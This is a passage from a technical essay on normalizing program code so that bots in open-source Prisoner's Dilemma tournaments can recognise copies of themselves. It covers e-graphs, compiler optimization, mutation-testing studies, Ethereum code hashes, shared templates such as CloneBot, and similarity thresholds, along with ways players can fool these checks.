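A normalizer can compare two programs by putting both into one e-graph and applying the rules. *HEC* (2025), a tool that checks whether a code transformation preserves a program's function, accepts two programs as equivalent if they end up in the same e-class. A normalizer can instead build a separate e-graph for each program and extract a normal form from it, such as the shortest program in the original program's e-class, with ties broken alphabetically.

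The normal form is reliable only if the rules run in both directions. Suciu and colleagues show why with a single rule, a → b. An e-graph that starts with only b will never contain a, because no rule rewrites b to a. Similarly, under the original rules, V4's e-graph contains BASE, but BASE's e-graph contains only BASE.

Suciu and colleagues prove that if the process finishes, it determines whether the rules make two expressions equal, provided that every rule is two-way and has the same variables on both sides. Two programs that are equivalent under the rules then belong to the same class, and so have the same shortest member.

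However, running rules in both directions can prevent the process from finishing. The reversed branch rule turns BASE's condition `x == y` into `not (x == y)`, then into `not not (x == y)`, and so on without end. Adding a rule that cancels two `not`s before a comparison stops this growth, because each new condition then falls into one of two existing classes. Suciu and colleagues prove that it is undecidable whether equality saturation finishes for a given program and set of rules, so no general method can tell in advance whether such a repair has worked. They also describe a test that examines only the rules. Passing it guarantees that saturation will finish, but some harmless sets of rules fail.

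In practice, tools also stop at a limit, such as a timeout. The equalities found by then are valid, but others may be missed. In a program game, the two players must miss the same ones. Suppose BASE and V4 each run the comparison, and BASE finds a match just before its time runs out, while V4 runs on a slower machine and finds none. BASE cooperates, V4 defects, and BASE gets 0. A limit on the number of steps removes the effect of machine speed, but the result may still depend on which program enters the e-graph first. The tournament can avoid the problem by running each comparison once and giving both programs the result.

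#### What it costs

Keeping every form takes memory, especially with rules that reorder and regroup sums. Rosin, Ullrich and Hack (2026) calculate in *Associativity and Commutativity in Equality Saturation* that a sum of n different variables ends up with exactly 2ⁿ − 1 e-classes, one for each way of choosing some of the variables, and 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + n + 1 e-nodes. Ten variables produce 1,023 classes and 57,012 nodes. Twenty produce about a million classes and 3.5 billion nodes, whereas an ordinary normalizer could sort the same 20 variables almost instantly.

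A short program can also make the process run forever. Rosin and colleagues start with a · 0 and the rule x · 0 = 0. The e-graph records that a · 0 and 0 are equal, so it also represents a · (a · 0). Regrouping gives (a · a) · 0, and the same steps can then repeat with ever longer products.

Rosin and colleagues reduce the cost by storing a sum as a multiset, a collection that ignores order but counts repetitions. This brings sorting's advantage into the e-graph. The sum of n variables then needs a number of nodes proportional to n, and the example with a · 0 finishes. The improvement has limits:

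- With an additional rule that splits a function of a sum into separate parts, the size still grows exponentially.
- The method can miss matches. It can't apply a rule for x + (−x) to a + b + −(a + b), because the multiset no longer contains a + b as a single item.

Production compilers limit rewriting for similar reasons. *Equality Saturation for Optimizing High-Level Julia IR* (2025) describes Cranelift, a compiler component for WebAssembly and Rust, as one of the first in production to use e-graphs. Cranelift looks for equalities only when it first adds a node, rather than repeating the search until it finds nothing new.

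For a tournament with short entries, a small confluent set of rules is a better choice than an e-graph. The rules quickly give each program a normal form, every player can check them, and the result doesn't depend on a time limit. An e-graph is more useful to the designer before the tournament, for finding equivalent programs that the rules fail to match.

Both methods can match programs only by using the equations they are given. V3 matches BASE only if some rule deletes unused assignments. V5 needs a rule that equates its loop with a comparison of two strings. Without that rule, V5 stays in a separate class however long the process runs.

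## Compiled code and intermediate representations

Compilers already apply many of the rewriting rules that a normalizer needs. To make programs faster and smaller, a C compiler deletes unused assignments, computes constants in advance and simplifies conditions. Tournament organizers could therefore compile every entry and compare the results instead of writing their own rules.

Compilers do most of this rewriting in an intermediate representation, a simplified language between source text and machine code. LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, uses one for C, C++ and several other languages. The optimizer, the part of the compiler that improves the code, runs a series of passes over this representation, each making one kind of change.

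### V3 and V4 in an optimizing compiler

In C, BASE could look like this:

```c
char play(const char *theirs, const char *mine) {
    if (same(theirs, mine))
        return 'C';
    else
        return 'D';
}
```

The tournament supplies a function, `same`, which compares the normal forms of two texts and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. V3 adds the line `int spare = 0;` at the start. V4 tests `!same(theirs, mine)` and swaps the two letters.

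The compiler first lowers the source code, which means replacing nested expressions and `if` statements with simple instructions, labels and jumps. In a simplified notation, V3 becomes:

```
start:
    spare = 0
    m = call same(theirs, mine)
    branch m, yes, no
yes:
    return 67
no:
    return 68
```

The numbers 67 and 68 are the character codes of C and D. The `branch` instruction continues at `yes` if m is 1 and at `no` if it is 0. V4 becomes:

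```
start:
    m = call same(theirs, mine)
    n = not m
    branch n, yes, no
yes:
    return 68
no:
    return 67
```

Dead-code elimination deletes instructions whose results nothing uses. It removes `spare = 0`, and V3 is then identical to BASE.

V4 needs more steps. The optimizer can apply its version of the branch rule, so that the program branches on `m` with the two targets exchanged. Nothing uses `n` after that, so dead-code elimination removes it. The two `return` instructions are still in the opposite order from BASE's, but each block only returns a constant. The optimizer can therefore replace the whole branch with a `select` instruction, which picks one of two values:

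```
m = call same(theirs, mine)
r = select m, 67, 68
return r
```

BASE and V3 reduce to the same three lines, as does V2 once the compiler has discarded its parameter names. V2-SWAP ends with `select m, 68, 67` and still doesn't match.

Many passes depend on static single assignment form (SSA), in which each variable receives a value at only one place in the program. Suppose that a player stores the move in a variable:

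```c
char move = 'C';
if (!same(theirs, mine))
    move = 'D';
return move;
```

The compiler splits `move` into three variables:

```
start:
    move1 = 67
    m = call same(theirs, mine)
    branch m, end, no
no:
    move2 = 68
    jump end
end:
    move3 = phi(move1 from start, move2 from no)
    return move3
```

The `phi` instruction chooses a value according to which block ran just before it. `move1` is always 67 and `move2` is always 68, so constant propagation replaces each variable with its value. The `phi` then chooses between 67 and 68 depending on `m`, which is what `select` does, so this program also reduces to BASE.

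Compilers also fold constants. *Comparing Mutation Testing at the Levels of Source Code and Compiler Intermediate Representation* (Hariri, Shi and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the Unix program chmod, where LLVM replaces `04000|02000|01000` with 3584. Value numbering finds computations that must give the same result and keeps only one. This can make a program that computes `k * k` twice match one that computes it once and stores the result.

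### Python and Java bytecode

Python also compiles source code into simple instructions, called bytecode, before running it. These instructions refer to local variables by number, so BASE and V2 have the same instructions. They refer to constants and global names by their positions in separate tables, so BASE and V2-SWAP also have the same instructions and differ only in whether "C" or "D" comes first in the table of constants. V2-RAW has the same instructions too, but its table of global names has `str` where BASE has `norm`. A normalizer that compares only the instructions therefore treats all four programs as the same, including the two that defect against BASE.

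The following table shows which variants match BASE in each kind of compiled code.

| Compared code | V1 | V2 | V2-SWAP | V2-RAW | V3 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python instructions only | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Python instructions, constants and global names | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Optimized C | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Python's compiler keeps V3's `spare = 0` because other code can look up local variables by name while the function runs. For V4, it turns the `not` into a jump on the opposite condition but leaves the two `return` statements in their original order. Python's lack of fixed types again limits what the compiler can prove in advance, as does a program's ability to replace functions while it runs.

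Java has fixed types, but its standard compiler, javac, optimizes very little. Schott, Ponta and colleagues (2024), in *Java Bytecode Normalization for Code Similarity Analysis*, explain that the Java virtual machine instead optimizes the program as it runs. To compare optimized Java programs, researchers often use Soot, a tool that rewrites Java bytecode.

### Trivial Compiler Equivalence

Software testers have measured how many harmless edits disappear when a program is compiled. In mutation testing, they make many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small edit such as `>` changed to `>=`, and check whether their tests detect the change. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can detect them, and testers waste time trying.

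In *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, Papadakis, Jia and colleagues (2015) proposed finding such equivalent mutants by compiling the original and the mutant and checking whether their machine code is identical. The same comparison finds duplicates, which are mutants that match each other but not the original. Duplicates matter in a tournament too, since any two entries may play each other.

In *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations*, Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues (2017) added Java to the 2015 study, which had covered C. For each language, they made mutants of six large open-source programs. They also tested the method on smaller sets of mutants that people had already identified by hand as equivalent.

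| | C, compiled with gcc | Java, optimized with Soot |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants of large programs | 129,161 | 68,183 |
| Identical to the original | 9,551 (7.4%) | 3,904 (5.7%) |
| Duplicates of another mutant | 27,163 (21%) | 3,687 (5.4%) |
| Known equivalent mutants | 990 | 196 |
| Share of these that the method found | about 30% | 54% |

The last row is the most relevant to a matching program because it gives the share of harmless edits that the compiler eliminated. The 7.4% and 5.7% are shares of all mutants, most of which behave differently from the original program.

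Most of the detections depended on optimization. Without it, gcc found 10% of the known equivalent mutants in C. Javac alone found none of the 196 in Java, while optimizing with Soot found 105. Compiling and comparing took less than three seconds per mutant in C, even at gcc's slowest setting.

Hariri and colleagues applied the method to 15 Unix utilities. It identified 5.1% of 36,528 source-code mutants as equivalent and 12.9% as duplicates. When they edited LLVM's intermediate representation instead, it identified 6.3% of about 100,000 mutants as equivalent and 13.9% as duplicates.

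All these mutants differ from the original by one edit, so the rates don't carry over to programs that two people wrote separately. As a rough illustration, suppose a compiler absorbs each harmless edit with 30% probability, independently of the others. It would then absorb all of five edits only about once in 400 attempts. Independently written programs usually differ in more than five places, and often in their whole structure.

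The rates also depend on the kind of edit. Of the 3,904 equivalent Java mutants in the large programs, 3,770 came from a single rule that inserts `++` or `--` next to a variable, which often has no effect. In `return a++;`, for example, the program returns the old value of `a` and never reads the new one. Soot handles this case well for the same reason it would handle V3.

### Tree patterns compared with compilation

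Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, repeated the Java experiment with a mutation tool that doesn't insert `++` or `--` in this way. They examined 1,992 mutants from seven projects by hand, which took more than 160 hours, and judged 215 to be equivalent. Comparing javac's output detected 7 of the 215 (3.3%), and adding Soot raised the total to 11 (5.1%), far below the earlier 54%.

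About a third of the 215 needed no more analysis than looking at the syntax tree, with its types and constants. The researchers therefore wrote ten rules that look for specific patterns, mostly in the tree, and these found 63 of the 215 (29%). For example:

- `list.size() > 0` and `list.size() != 0` are equivalent because a list can't have a negative size.
- A loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one can stop at `i < n` or `i != n`, provided that `n` is a length and nothing in the loop changes `i` or `n`.
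- The initial value of a variable doesn't matter if the program always replaces it before reading it.

On almost 1.2 million mutants from 19 projects, the ten rules found 8,776 equivalent ones in 1.26 hours of computing time. Javac with Soot found 2,124 and took 2,938 hours, because it had to compile every mutant. The two methods complement each other, since Javac with Soot found 271 that the rules missed. Of those, 222 changed a value that the program never reads. Compilation time matters little in a tournament, because it is about nine seconds per program.

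The rules owe part of their success to knowledge that a compiler may not use, such as the fact that sizes are never negative. The same knowledge makes some of them unsound. Kushigian and colleagues point out that a programmer can write a collection with a `size` method that returns a negative number. A player could do this on purpose:

```java
return list.size() > 0 ? "C" : "D";
```

If `size` returns −1, this program defects, but a version with `!=` cooperates. The researchers found no wrong matches among the mutants they labeled by hand, but those mutants came from ordinary software, where nobody was trying to fool the rules.

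### Why optimizers give different results

Compiler developers want fast code and have no reason to make all equivalent programs compile to the same code. A compiler's optimization passes are not confluent as a whole, so their order can affect the result, and some passes change the code only if the change seems likely to make it run faster.

A higher optimization level can match fewer variants than a lower one. In the study by Kintis and colleagues, gcc's `-O2` setting detected 301 of the 990 known equivalent mutants in C, and the more aggressive `-O3` detected 300. The gap was larger in one part of the text editor Vim, where the mildest setting, `-O`, found 88% of the equivalent mutants detected by at least one setting, while `-O3` found only 63%. A tournament has to fix the exact compiler version and settings, and might do better to test several settings than to choose the strongest.

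Kushigian and colleagues noticed that the optimizer Soot sometimes produces different output from the same input file. Their count of equivalent mutants differed by only one between two runs. In a program game, however, two identical copies of BASE could fail to match and both defect, which never happens when programs compare raw texts. The tournament can prevent this by compiling each distinct text once and reusing the result.

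A further problem is undefined behavior. The C standard places no requirements on what happens when a program does certain things, such as adding 1 to the largest number that an `int` can hold. Compilers may optimize as though this never occurs. Consider a CliqueBot with an extra condition, where `x` is a number that the program has calculated:

```c
if (same(theirs, mine) && x + 1 > x)
    return 'C';
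else
    return 'D';
```

An optimizer may treat `x + 1 > x` as always true and delete the comparison, along with the code that calculates `x`. The program then has the same optimized code as BASE. But if `x` is the largest `int`, `x + 1` typically wraps around to a negative number in the unoptimized version, and the program defects. If the tournament compares optimized code but runs unoptimized code, a player can exploit BASE this way.

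As with the SAML flaw, the remedy is to run exactly the code that the tournament compared. Then neither undefined behavior nor a compiler bug can make matching entries behave differently on the same inputs.

Programs with identical machine code can still behave differently if they use information other than their inputs. Hariri and colleagues found tests that gave different results for such programs because the results depended on something outside the program, such as timing or the state of the disk. A tournament would therefore have to block access to clocks, random numbers and files, or supply the same values to every entry.

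### Normalizers for LLVM and Java

LLVM now includes a pass that normalizes code rather than making it faster, which Fargnoli (2024) added in October with *Add IRNormalizer Pass*. It removes differences in names and order so that compiler developers can more easily see the remaining differences between two versions of a program after different passes.

According to the current source code, LLVM's *IRNormalizer.cpp*, the pass works on one function at a time:

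1. It numbers the function's parameters.
2. It moves instructions closer to where the program first uses their results, but only within a basic block, a stretch of code without jumps.
3. It names each instruction according to its operation and operands, so that matching instructions get matching names.
4. It can sort the operands of operations such as addition, where the order makes no difference.

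Instructions that use memory or have side effects keep their order. According to a comment in the code, a read could otherwise move past a write to the same location and return a different value.

The pass doesn't reduce all equivalent programs to a single form. For that reason, "normalize" describes it better than "canonicalize", and michalpaszkowski corrected a comment accordingly in a 2023 code review. The pass doesn't delete unused code or sort basic blocks, though sorting them is on the developers' to-do list. Before the optimizer introduces `select`, V4 has its two `return` blocks in the opposite order from BASE, so this pass alone wouldn't match them. It would be more useful after the ordinary optimizer, to remove the remaining differences in order and naming.

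Java normalizers address a different problem. The same source code can compile to different bytecode with different compilers. Schott and colleagues measured this on more than 300 popular projects. Changing the compiler from version 11 to 17 altered 24% of the compiled files. Keeping version 11 but setting it to target Java 11 instead of Java 8 altered 46%. Switching between three suppliers of the same compiler version altered none.

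The tool jNorm first converts bytecode to Jimple, Soot's intermediate representation, which has 15 kinds of instruction, while bytecode has more than 200. It then runs standard optimizations, rewrites 16 kinds of difference between compilers, and renames the local variables. One of these differences is how compilers compile string concatenation, which changed between Java 8 and 11.

The general optimizations contributed little. For the change from Java 8 to 11, 9,654 of 42,690 Jimple files differed before optimization, and the same number differed afterward. The rules for specific compiler differences reduced this to 110, and a more aggressive version of them reduced it to 88. A normalizer for independently compiled programs would need such rules, but a tournament can do without them by compiling every entry itself.

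Using jNorm in a program game would also be risky. Schott and colleagues say they aim to preserve only the information useful for measuring similarity, not the program's full behavior. One of the 16 differences is the presence of type checks. A failed type check stops a Java program with an error, so a normalizer that removes these checks could merge a program that crashes with one that keeps running. Some of the remaining differences came from incorrect optimizations in Soot.

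*DALEQ* (2025), a later tool, is closer to what a matching program needs. It aims for a sound but incomplete comparison of Java bytecode. It also explains each verdict, so a player could check why two entries did or didn't match.

### Ethereum contracts

Programs on the Ethereum blockchain, called smart contracts, hold money and carry out transactions, and they can already read each other's compiled code. A contract can look up the hash of another contract's code and compare it with the hash of its own, so a CliqueBot needs only one comparison. But contracts can't run the compiler for Solidity, the main language for writing them, according to Sourcify, a service that checks contracts against their source code. Any normalization of source code therefore has to happen before a player puts the contract on the blockchain.

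Compilation should remove differences in comments and variable names, but by default these differences still change the Solidity compiler's output. The compiler writes a metadata file with its settings and a hash of each source file, then appends a hash of the metadata file to the compiled code. Sourcify's *Matches* explains that changing one byte of the source therefore changes the compiled code. If V1 and BASE were Solidity contracts, their instructions would be identical, but their code hashes would differ and both would defect.

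Sourcify separates two results when it recompiles published source code and compares the output with a contract on the blockchain:

- In an exact match, the compiled code agrees, including the metadata hash. Adding a comment or renaming a variable breaks the match.
- In a plain match, everything except the metadata hash agrees. The source code may differ in comments, variable names or file paths.

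A CliqueBot contract could use the second kind of comparison by copying the opponent's code, removing the metadata from the end, and hashing the rest. Players could also agree to turn off the metadata hash in the compiler. According to Sourcify's *We Need to Talk About the On-Chain Metadata Hash*, many projects do this because the hash changes even when someone only moves a source file to another folder. Players would still need to use the same compiler version and settings.

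However, removing the metadata can hide differences in source code. A contract has two pieces of compiled code: creation code, which runs once when the contract is added to the blockchain, and runtime code, which stays there and handles later calls. Sourcify gives an example of two contracts with the same runtime code that record different owners during creation. Only the metadata hash shows that their source code differs.

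For a program game, even an exact match isn't enough if a contract stores data. This contract receives a move when a player creates it:

```solidity
contract Player {
    bytes1 move;
    constructor(bytes1 m) { move = m; }
    function play(address theirs) public view returns (bytes1) {
        return theirs.codehash == address(this).codehash
            ? move : bytes1("D");
    }
}
```

One player can create the contract with "C" and another with "D". The source code, metadata hash and runtime code are identical, so the two contracts match, but the first cooperates and the second defects. The contracts differ in their storage, which the code hash doesn't cover.

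Declaring `move` as `immutable` would fix this contract, because Solidity writes immutable values into the runtime code. The two code hashes would then differ, and both contracts would defect. But Sourcify ignores immutable values in both kinds of match, because they aren't available at compile time. A CliqueBot that copied this rule would again cooperate with the contract that defects.

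## Inserted, deleted and reordered statements

An optimizing compiler matches V3 with BASE because it deletes assignments that nothing uses. But an inserted statement isn't always harmless. V3-EARLY also adds a single line to BASE:

```python
def play(theirs, mine):
    # cooperate only with a match
    return "D"
    if norm(theirs) == norm(mine):
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

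Python leaves the function at the first `return`, so V3-EARLY always defects. Both programs are type 3 clones of BASE.

No useful normalizer can ignore every insertion, deletion and reordering of statements. If every pair of programs that differ by one statement had the same normal form, then all programs would have the same one, because a player can turn any program into any other by inserting the new statements one at a time and then deleting the old ones. A designer can instead delete only statements that have no effect, compare only a part of the program that the players have agreed on, or give up normal forms and accept programs that are nearly alike.

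### Deleting statements that have no effect

A program dependence graph shows which statements can affect a program's result. It has a node for each statement and each condition, and two kinds of arrow:

- A data dependence leads from a statement that sets a variable to one that may read that value.
- A control dependence leads from a condition to each statement that the condition can cause to run or not to run.

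The normalizer first deletes code that can never run. It then starts at the remaining `return` statements, follows the arrows backward, and keeps only what it reaches.

In V3, both `return` statements depend on the condition, which depends on `theirs` and `mine`. No arrow leads from `spare = 0` to any of these, so the normalizer deletes that statement and V3 becomes BASE. In V3-EARLY, the normalizer deletes everything after the first `return`, leaving a function that only returns "D".

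The arrows don't show everything that matters. Suppose that a player replaces V3's extra line with this one:

```python
    spare = theirs[500]
```

The line looks up a character in the opponent's text and stores it in a variable that nothing reads. BASE has only about 140 characters, so the program stops with an error when it plays BASE. A normalizer that relies on the arrows alone deletes the line, so BASE finds a match and cooperates. If the tournament counts a crash as defection, the program gets 5.

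An endless loop such as `while True: pass` causes the same trouble, because it sets no variable but can keep a program from finishing. A sound normalizer can therefore delete a statement only if it can show that the statement always finishes, never fails, and changes nothing that other code reads. `spare = 0` passes this test as long as the program doesn't look up its local variables by name, but a call to an unknown function usually doesn't.

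### Sorting independent statements

Players may also write the same statements in a different order. One player's function might contain these lines:

```python
    x = norm(theirs)
    y = norm(mine)
    return "C" if x == y else "D"
```

Another player might compute `y` first:

```python
    y = norm(mine)
    x = norm(theirs)
    return "C" if x == y else "D"
```

The graph has no arrow between the two assignments, so either order gives the same result. A normalizer can produce a standard order by repeatedly taking the alphabetically first remaining statement whose dependencies have all been placed.

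Numbering the variables before sorting worked for the operands of `==`, but here the numbers depend on the order of the statements, so the first player's `x` becomes `v2` and the second player's becomes `v3`. The solution is to sort the assignments by what they compute, written in terms of the parameters, and to number the new variables afterward. The two assignments compute `norm(v0)` and `norm(v1)`, so both programs end up with `v2 = norm(v0)` followed by `v3 = norm(v1)`.

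This doesn't work for every loop, because a statement can depend on its own result from an earlier iteration, and writing out what it computes would never end. The normalizer can keep the original order in such loops, but this loses some matches.

Statements can also depend on each other through shared data:

```python
def play(theirs, mine):
    moves = ["C", "D"]
    a = moves.pop()
    b = moves.pop()
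    return b
```

Each `pop` removes the last item from the list and returns it, so `b` is "C" and the program cooperates. Swapping the two `pop` lines makes `b` "D", and the program defects. Neither line reads the other's variable, but both change the list. The graph therefore needs an arrow between any two statements that might use the same data if at least one might change it.

JPlag, a tool for finding copied programming assignments, applies the same idea to sequences of tokens. Before comparing two submissions, it can remove statements that have no effect and put independent ones in a standard order. This counters the common trick of disguising copied homework by scattering useless statements through it. However, JPlag's tokens record only the kind of each element, such as an assignment or a `return`, and omit names and literals, so BASE and V2-SWAP would look the same.

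### Comparing only an agreed part

Players can agree to compare only part of their programs instead of analyzing the whole. Howard proposes comparing only the subroutines that play the game. This answers the objection that two players with the same program are arguably one individual, so their game isn't a real Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs that share only a subroutine could even keep records of earlier games, as long as they don't use those records to choose a move. Howard compares the subroutine to a gene for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma.

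Players tried a similar idea in the 2013 LessWrong tournament. Programs handled each other's source as Scheme expressions, which are nested lists, as the sample entry in *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament* shows. A program could therefore check an opponent against a pattern with a gap. One reader proposed a shared template whose fixed part cooperates with any opponent that fits the template. Each player fills the gap with code for playing against everyone else. The first version was full of bugs, and the rule against copying other players' code then prohibited the template.

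In Python, such a template could look like this:

```python
def play(theirs, mine):
    if shared(theirs) == shared(mine):
        return "C"
    return other(theirs, mine)

# free part
def other(theirs, mine):
    return "D"
```

The tournament supplies `shared`, which returns the normal form of everything above the line `# free part`. Players may write whatever they like below that line.

#### What the free part must not do

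The free part must be unable to change the program's move against any opponent that the comparison accepts. The template seems to guarantee this, because it calls `other` only after the comparison has failed. But in Python, a later definition replaces an earlier one with the same name, so a player can add this at the end of the file:

```python
def play(theirs, mine):
    return "D"
```

This program leaves the shared part unchanged, so honest members cooperate with it while it defects against them. A player could also leave `play` unchanged and redefine `shared` so that it never returns the same value twice. The agreed part must therefore include everything that its result depends on, which can be found by following the arrows of a dependence graph. A tournament can enforce this by running the shared part separately and loading a player's `other` only when the comparison fails.

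This condition is weaker than soundness, because two members with different versions of `other` may treat outsiders differently. They still cooperate with each other, but they aren't always in equilibrium. If one member's `other` always returns "C", the opposing player can switch to an unconditional defector and get 5 instead of 3. If `other` is FairBot, which cooperates only after proving that the opponent will, switching to a defector doesn't help. The free part can then gain cooperation from some outsiders, which a plain CliqueBot can't do.

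If the free part can set the move, its owner has what Duclaux and colleagues call undetectable deviations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even if only one player has them, both players defect in any equilibrium without randomization. The player who has them must play a best response to the opponent's move, which means defecting. The other player would then get S by cooperating but can get at least P by always defecting, so it defects too.

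#### CloneBot in the Darwin Game

A group of players tested a template in the Darwin Game, a tournament on LessWrong in 2020. On each turn, two programs each named a number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added to 5 or less, each program scored its own number. Otherwise, neither scored. Two cooperating programs could alternate between 3 and 2, averaging 2.5 points each per turn. Programs that scored well had more copies in the next round.

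The player Vanilla_cabs wrote the template, CloneBot, and eight players submitted versions of it. Another member published the full code in *Explanation of my strategy and thought process in chronological order*. In games between clones, the bots cooperated until round 90, and then each player's own code, called the payload, took over.

To recognize a clone, the program first normalized the layout of both sources by splitting them into lines, replacing tabs with spaces, and removing blanks at the ends of lines. It then compared everything before the payload. Before round 90, the payload's text affected play only by helping to decide which clone started with 3. That rule couldn't choose between identical payloads, so Vanilla_cabs advised players to add a personal comment to make theirs different.

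The first version of the check ignored everything after the start of the payload. A player could change how the program played from the start by adding a `__new__` method there, which Python calls when it creates an object. The member who published the code had planned to do this. Vanilla_cabs later said the weakness was a deliberate test, and that only one of about three people who saw the code early reported it. The final version required every line of the payload to start with eight spaces, which kept the payload inside its own method.

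One player still got around the check after more than eight hours of work, using the group separator, an obscure control character. Python's `splitlines` function, which the check used, treats it as a line break, but the Python interpreter doesn't. In the second half of the shared code, starting at a comment, the player replaced the line breaks with group separators. Python then read all of it as one long comment and went on to the player's own code. The check turned the separators back into line breaks, so the text matched the shared code exactly.

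The resulting entry, EarlyBirdMimicBot, still cooperated with the clones until round 90, but could use its own strategy against everyone else. It won the official run, according to *The Darwin Game*. It had other advantages besides the trick, since it simulated simple opponents and had two friendly entries to help it. If the tournament had run the normalized text that the check compared, the separators would have become real line breaks and the shared code would have run as usual.

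### Accepting a near match

A matching program could also accept any opponent whose code is similar enough to its own. One common measure is the tree edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turn one syntax tree into another. Each change inserts a node, deletes a node or changes a node's label. Longer programs tend to have more differences, so Duclaux and colleagues divide by the size of the larger tree:

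d(x, y) = (number of changes) / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

The result is 0 for identical trees. A simplified tree for BASE has 13 nodes:

```
play
  theirs
  mine
  if
    ==
      norm
        theirs
      norm
        mine
    return
      "C"
    return
      "D"
```

V3 adds three nodes: the assignment, the variable `spare` and the number 0. Its tree has 16 nodes, so its distance from BASE is 3/16, or about 0.19. The table gives the distances for other variants, calculated the same way.

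| Program | Changes from BASE | Distance | Behaves like BASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-EARLY | 2 insertions | 2/15 = 0.13 | no |
| V2-SWAP | 2 new labels | 2/13 = 0.15 | no |
| V3 | 3 insertions | 3/16 = 0.19 | yes |
| V4 | 1 insertion, 2 new labels | 3/14 = 0.21 | yes |
| V5 | at least 22 insertions | at least 0.63 | yes |

The two programs closest to BASE are the two that behave differently from it. Any program whose threshold accepts V3 also accepts V3-EARLY, which then defects and gets a payoff of 5, so two copies of such a program are not in equilibrium.

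A stricter threshold helps only if programs are short. Adding `return "D"` at the start of a program with n nodes always takes two node insertions, so the distance is at most 2/(n + 2). With a threshold of 0.01, the defector passes whenever the original program has at least 198 nodes.

#### Why no normalizer can apply a threshold

Near matches also don't form classes. Let V3-TWO be V3 with a second unused assignment, `extra = 0`, so that its tree has 19 nodes. The distances are:

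- BASE to V3: 3/16 = 0.19
- V3 to V3-TWO: 3/19 = 0.16
- BASE to V3-TWO: 6/19 = 0.32

With a threshold of 0.2, BASE matches V3 and V3 matches V3-TWO, but BASE doesn't match V3-TWO. No normalizer can reproduce these results, because sharing a normal form is transitive.

In a tournament, V3 would cooperate with the other two programs, but those two would defect against each other. All three behave alike apart from this comparison, so the threshold treats harmless variants as different, while it also accepts defectors as matches. Deleting unused assignments would give all three the same normal form.

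### Similar code and similar behavior

Duclaux and colleagues compared tree edit distance with a behavioral distance on a library of eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The behavioral distance between two programs is the number of opponents against which they choose different moves. Programs that are close by one measure can be far apart by the other. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, so they differ against all eight opponents, but changing one label turns one program's tree into the other's. DBot and EBot differ much more in code, with DBot simulating its opponent once and EBot up to three times, but they choose different moves only against DefectBot.

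In the experiments, each program received a list of probabilities for which of the eight programs it was facing, instead of its opponent's code. Programs close to the real opponent had higher probabilities. A program cooperated if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with was at least α, which the researchers call caution.

The researchers also varied transparency, the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed. It ranges from 0, where the information does not narrow down the opponent's identity, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly. The table gives the lowest transparency at which the researchers found an equilibrium with full cooperation.

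| Caution α | Tree edit distance | Behavioral distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Less cautious programs needed less transparency with tree edit distance than with behavioral distance, and the reverse was true for more cautious programs. In simulations where successful programs became more common, every population ended in full cooperation when transparency was at or above the required level.

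Some outcomes in the library depend on an unsolved problem in logic, and the figures assume one answer to it. If the other answer is correct, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but it no longer begins at a single level.

We can learn little from the results about whether a near match is safe in an open tournament, because players in the experiments could choose only from the eight programs, and none of these was a defector disguised as a copy of a cooperator. Behavioral distance would detect such a program, but computing it requires knowing what each program does against every opponent in the library.

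#### A game where thresholds work

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study a game in which accepting a near match does support cooperation. Each player submits only a number, the threshold θ. Each program then observes the difference between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program, and cooperates if the total is at most its own threshold. With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, for example, the difference is 1/4, so the first program cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2. If both players choose 1, both programs always cooperate. If one player then lowers the threshold to 1 − s, where s is at most 1/2, that player's program defects with probability 2s and the opponent's with probability s. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains a player 1 point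 and the opponent's cooperation is worth 3, so the player gains 2s and loses 3s. Both players choosing 1 is therefore an equilibrium. This works because the programs differ only in their thresholds, so a player can't defect more often without becoming measurably different. Source code doesn't guarantee this, as V3-EARLY shows.

#### Similarity checks written by a language model

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar opponents. The programs had to judge similarity with ordinary tools such as text searches, without calling a language model. In each of 10 runs, the model independently wrote two programs, which played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

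The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. When both had cooperated in the previous round, they cooperated in 305 of 306 cases. Exact matching would probably not produce this much cooperation between separately written programs.

However, the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and, if the code analysis was inconclusive, falling back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. Two programs that start by cooperating and then play tit-for-tat cooperate in every round without reading any code. The results therefore don't show how much comparing source code contributed to cooperation. Running the same experiment with the opponent's code hidden would help to measure this.

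Some of the suggested checks would also be easy to fool. One counts how often "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the opponent's strings or return values. A defector could raise its "COOPERATE" count with an unused assignment such as `spare = "COOPERATE COOPERATE"`. Like the idle line in V3, this assignment does nothing when the defector runs, but it could change the move of the program checking it.

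## Programs written independently to do the same thing

V5, the type 4 clone in the test set, behaves like BASE, but none of the normalizers so far has matched the two. It compares the lengths of the normal forms and then their characters one by one, instead of using `==`. Two players who agree on a strategy and then write their own files could easily end up with programs this different.

### Why V5 doesn't match BASE

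Standardizing layout and variable names still leaves V5 with an assignment, two `if` statements and a loop, while BASE has a single `if`. The polarity rules rewrite V5's two `!=` tests but leave the loop in place. Dead-code elimination deletes nothing, because every line of V5 can affect the result. An optimizing compiler can't replace the loop with a fixed series of comparisons either, because the string length is unknown until the program runs.

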